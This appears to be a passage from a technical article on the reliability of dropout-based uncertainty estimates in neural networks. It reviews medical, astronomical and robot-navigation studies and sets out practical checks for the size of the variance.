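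Hauke and colleagues tested how an AI agent that supports clinical decisions uses a classifier's uncertainty estimates. For 500 cases with eight possible findings each, the agent either accepted the classifier's finding or escalated it for further checks. The agent caught 63 per cent of the classifier's errors when given the raw probabilities and standard deviations, and 79 per cent when given a yes-or-no warning calculated from the same numbers. On findings with above-average uncertainty, the warning reduced confident misdiagnoses from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent, partly because the agent escalated 84 per cent of those findings instead of 66 per cent.

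The warning used a cut-off fitted to validation data, so it depends on the size of the uncertainty values and would need refitting after retraining. Much of its benefit did not come from dropout. A warning based on the ordinary probability alone raised the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points, and adding the dropout standard deviation increased that gain to 16 points.

In the astronomical study, Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) tested whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on 18,382 images of galaxies in nine classes, then added about 15,000 test images of other types, such as merging and irregular galaxies. They compared ordinary training, training with a loss based on the distance to a typical example of each class, and training with that loss combined with 50 dropout passes. They do not report the dropout rate or any tuning of it.

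The main detection test depends on how the system ranks images, because the cut-off is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images and the test then measures the share of unfamiliar ones rejected. The distance-based loss raised that share by nearly 90 per cent relative to ordinary training, and adding dropout roughly preserved the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images. The calibration error was 0.0095 with ordinary training, 0.0026 with the distance-based loss and 0.0033 after adding dropout. By these figures, dropout made calibration slightly worse, although Prakash and colleagues credit it with a further improvement.

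With dropout, the cut-offs ranged from 0.541 to 0.991 across classes. For one class, adding dropout moved the cut-off from 0.762 to 0.853. A single cut-off for all classes, or one carried over from the network without dropout, would therefore not have accepted the intended share of each class.

### Robots that keep a margin

Robot navigation is a more direct test of the size of the uncertainty estimate. In *Deep Network Uncertainty Maps for Indoor Navigation*, Verdoja, Lundell and Kyrki (2018) trained a network to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, including glass walls and tables that a laser scanner misses. They set the dropout rate to 0.5 and do not report tuning it. The robot's map spread each obstacle over a distance that depended on the standard deviation of the predictions from 50 passes.

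The dropout uncertainty rose strongly with the predicted distance, although they argue that the two should be unrelated for this sensor. When the robot was close to an obstacle, the map treated almost any estimate as certain and failed to capture tables and windows. They then planned 400 paths in a simulation of the building:

| Map | Paths with a collision |
|---|---|
| Laser map without uncertainty | 23 |
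| Dropout uncertainty | 76 |
| Separate uncertainty network, Gaussian errors | 71 |
| Separate uncertainty network, Laplace errors | 0 |

Using dropout uncertainty was worse than using none. But the dropout rate may not have been the main cause, because the separate network with Gaussian errors did almost as badly. Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large errors, solved the problem. The comparison also disadvantages dropout, because Verdoja and colleagues trained the separate networks to predict the whole error but used the dropout variance without a noise term.

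An earlier study let robots learn from gentle collisions. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained networks to give each planned movement a score, which a logistic function L converts to a probability of collision. The robot planned with a more cautious probability:

L(mean score + λ × standard deviation of the score)

The robot calculated a cautious collision probability by adding λ standard deviations to the mean score before converting it to a probability. It then multiplied this probability by the square of its speed to get a collision penalty, so it slowed down when it was uncertain. Suppose the mean score is −3, which corresponds to a collision probability of 5 per cent. With λ = 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the cautious probability is 27 per cent. If the reported standard deviation is four times too small,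 the cautious probability is 8 per cent, and the robot drives faster than it should. If it is four times too large, the probability is 99 per cent, and the robot barely moves.

Kahn and colleagues combined dropout with networks trained on resampled data. They used 50 networks and a dropout rate of 0.2 in simulation, but five networks and a rate of 0.05 on real vehicles. They do not report tuning either rate. They did vary λ. Halving the standard deviation and doubling λ gives the same behaviour, so λ can compensate for a constant error in scale, but not for an error that changes as the robot collects data.

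In simulation, replacing the uncertainty estimates with a constant either failed to make training safer or made the drone much too slow. This suggests that the estimates distinguished between situations rather than simply making the drone more cautious. In two experiments on a real model car, using the uncertainty reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13 per cent. A real drone also crashed less but took longer to approach its target speed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that overestimated uncertainty may be one reason for the delay. Since they combined dropout with another source of uncertainty, the results do not show how well dropout would have worked alone.

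### Checks a user can make

Four checks can help a user who relies on the size of the variance. For the one-layer network with 3,200 readings, σ = 1 and a dropout rate of 0.2, they would give:

| Check | Correct result | Dropout result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a random quarter of the data | Standard deviation doubles, from 0.018 to 0.035 | Stays at 0.22 |
| Add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the training outcomes and retrain | Rises to 0.056 | Stays at about 0.22 |
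| Train many networks on resampled data and compare their predictions | Spread of about 0.018 | 0.22, about 12 times the spread |
| Count how many new readings fall within two total standard deviations of the prediction | 95.5% | 96.0% |

**Retraining on subsets** shows whether the variance responds to the amount of data. Each run should use the same number of weight updates, so that the user does not mistake the effect of longer training for that of more data. A variance that does not fall as data is added is a clear warning. One that falls may still fall at the wrong rate, because the doubling in the table need not hold for a large network and the right factor there is usually unknown. A standard deviation that is ten times too large for every subset would also pass this check.

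**Adding noise** to the targets is another check, since the dropout variance should then rise. It rose far too little when Verdoja and Kyrki used noisier targets, but a larger rise doesn't prove that the estimate is good, because a flexible network may be fitting the noise. To calculate how large the rise should be, the user needs to know roughly how noisy the original data were. The check also reveals little about inputs far from the training data.

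Separately trained networks can reveal an error in the absolute size of the uncertainty estimate, but the user should train each one on a different resample. If several one-layer networks train to convergence on the same readings, they all reach the same weights, and their spread is zero even if there are only three readings. Resampling fixes this but cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. Such an error affected two of the test runs in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, where the ensemble's bands contained the true position only 5 and 6 per cent of the time. The ensemble's bands averaged 7.7 mm wide and the dropout bands 13.8 mm. Lowering the dropout rate to match the ensemble would have made the dropout bands too narrow in those two runs.

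**Interval coverage** is the most direct check for someone who keeps a safety margin, because it compares the margin with actual errors. However, it is a weak check on epistemic uncertainty when outcomes are noisy. In the table, a dropout variance 160 times too large changes the coverage by only half a percentage point, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 7,000 new readings. Coverage is more informative without measurement noise, as in the crash study, but errors at neighbouring time steps there are related, so the five runs of 101 steps each provide far fewer than 505 independent tests.

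Average coverage can also hide errors that cancel. In the earlier example of a gap in the data, the reported standard deviation was 0.71 everywhere, instead of 0.1 near the data and 1 in the gap. Without noise, intervals of two standard deviations almost always contain the true value near the data, but only 84 per cent of the time in the gap. The average of 92 per cent is close to the intended 95 per cent. Calculating coverage separately for large and small predictions, and for inputs near to and far from the training data, would show the difference. The user may have to collect or simulate enough inputs far from the data for this check.
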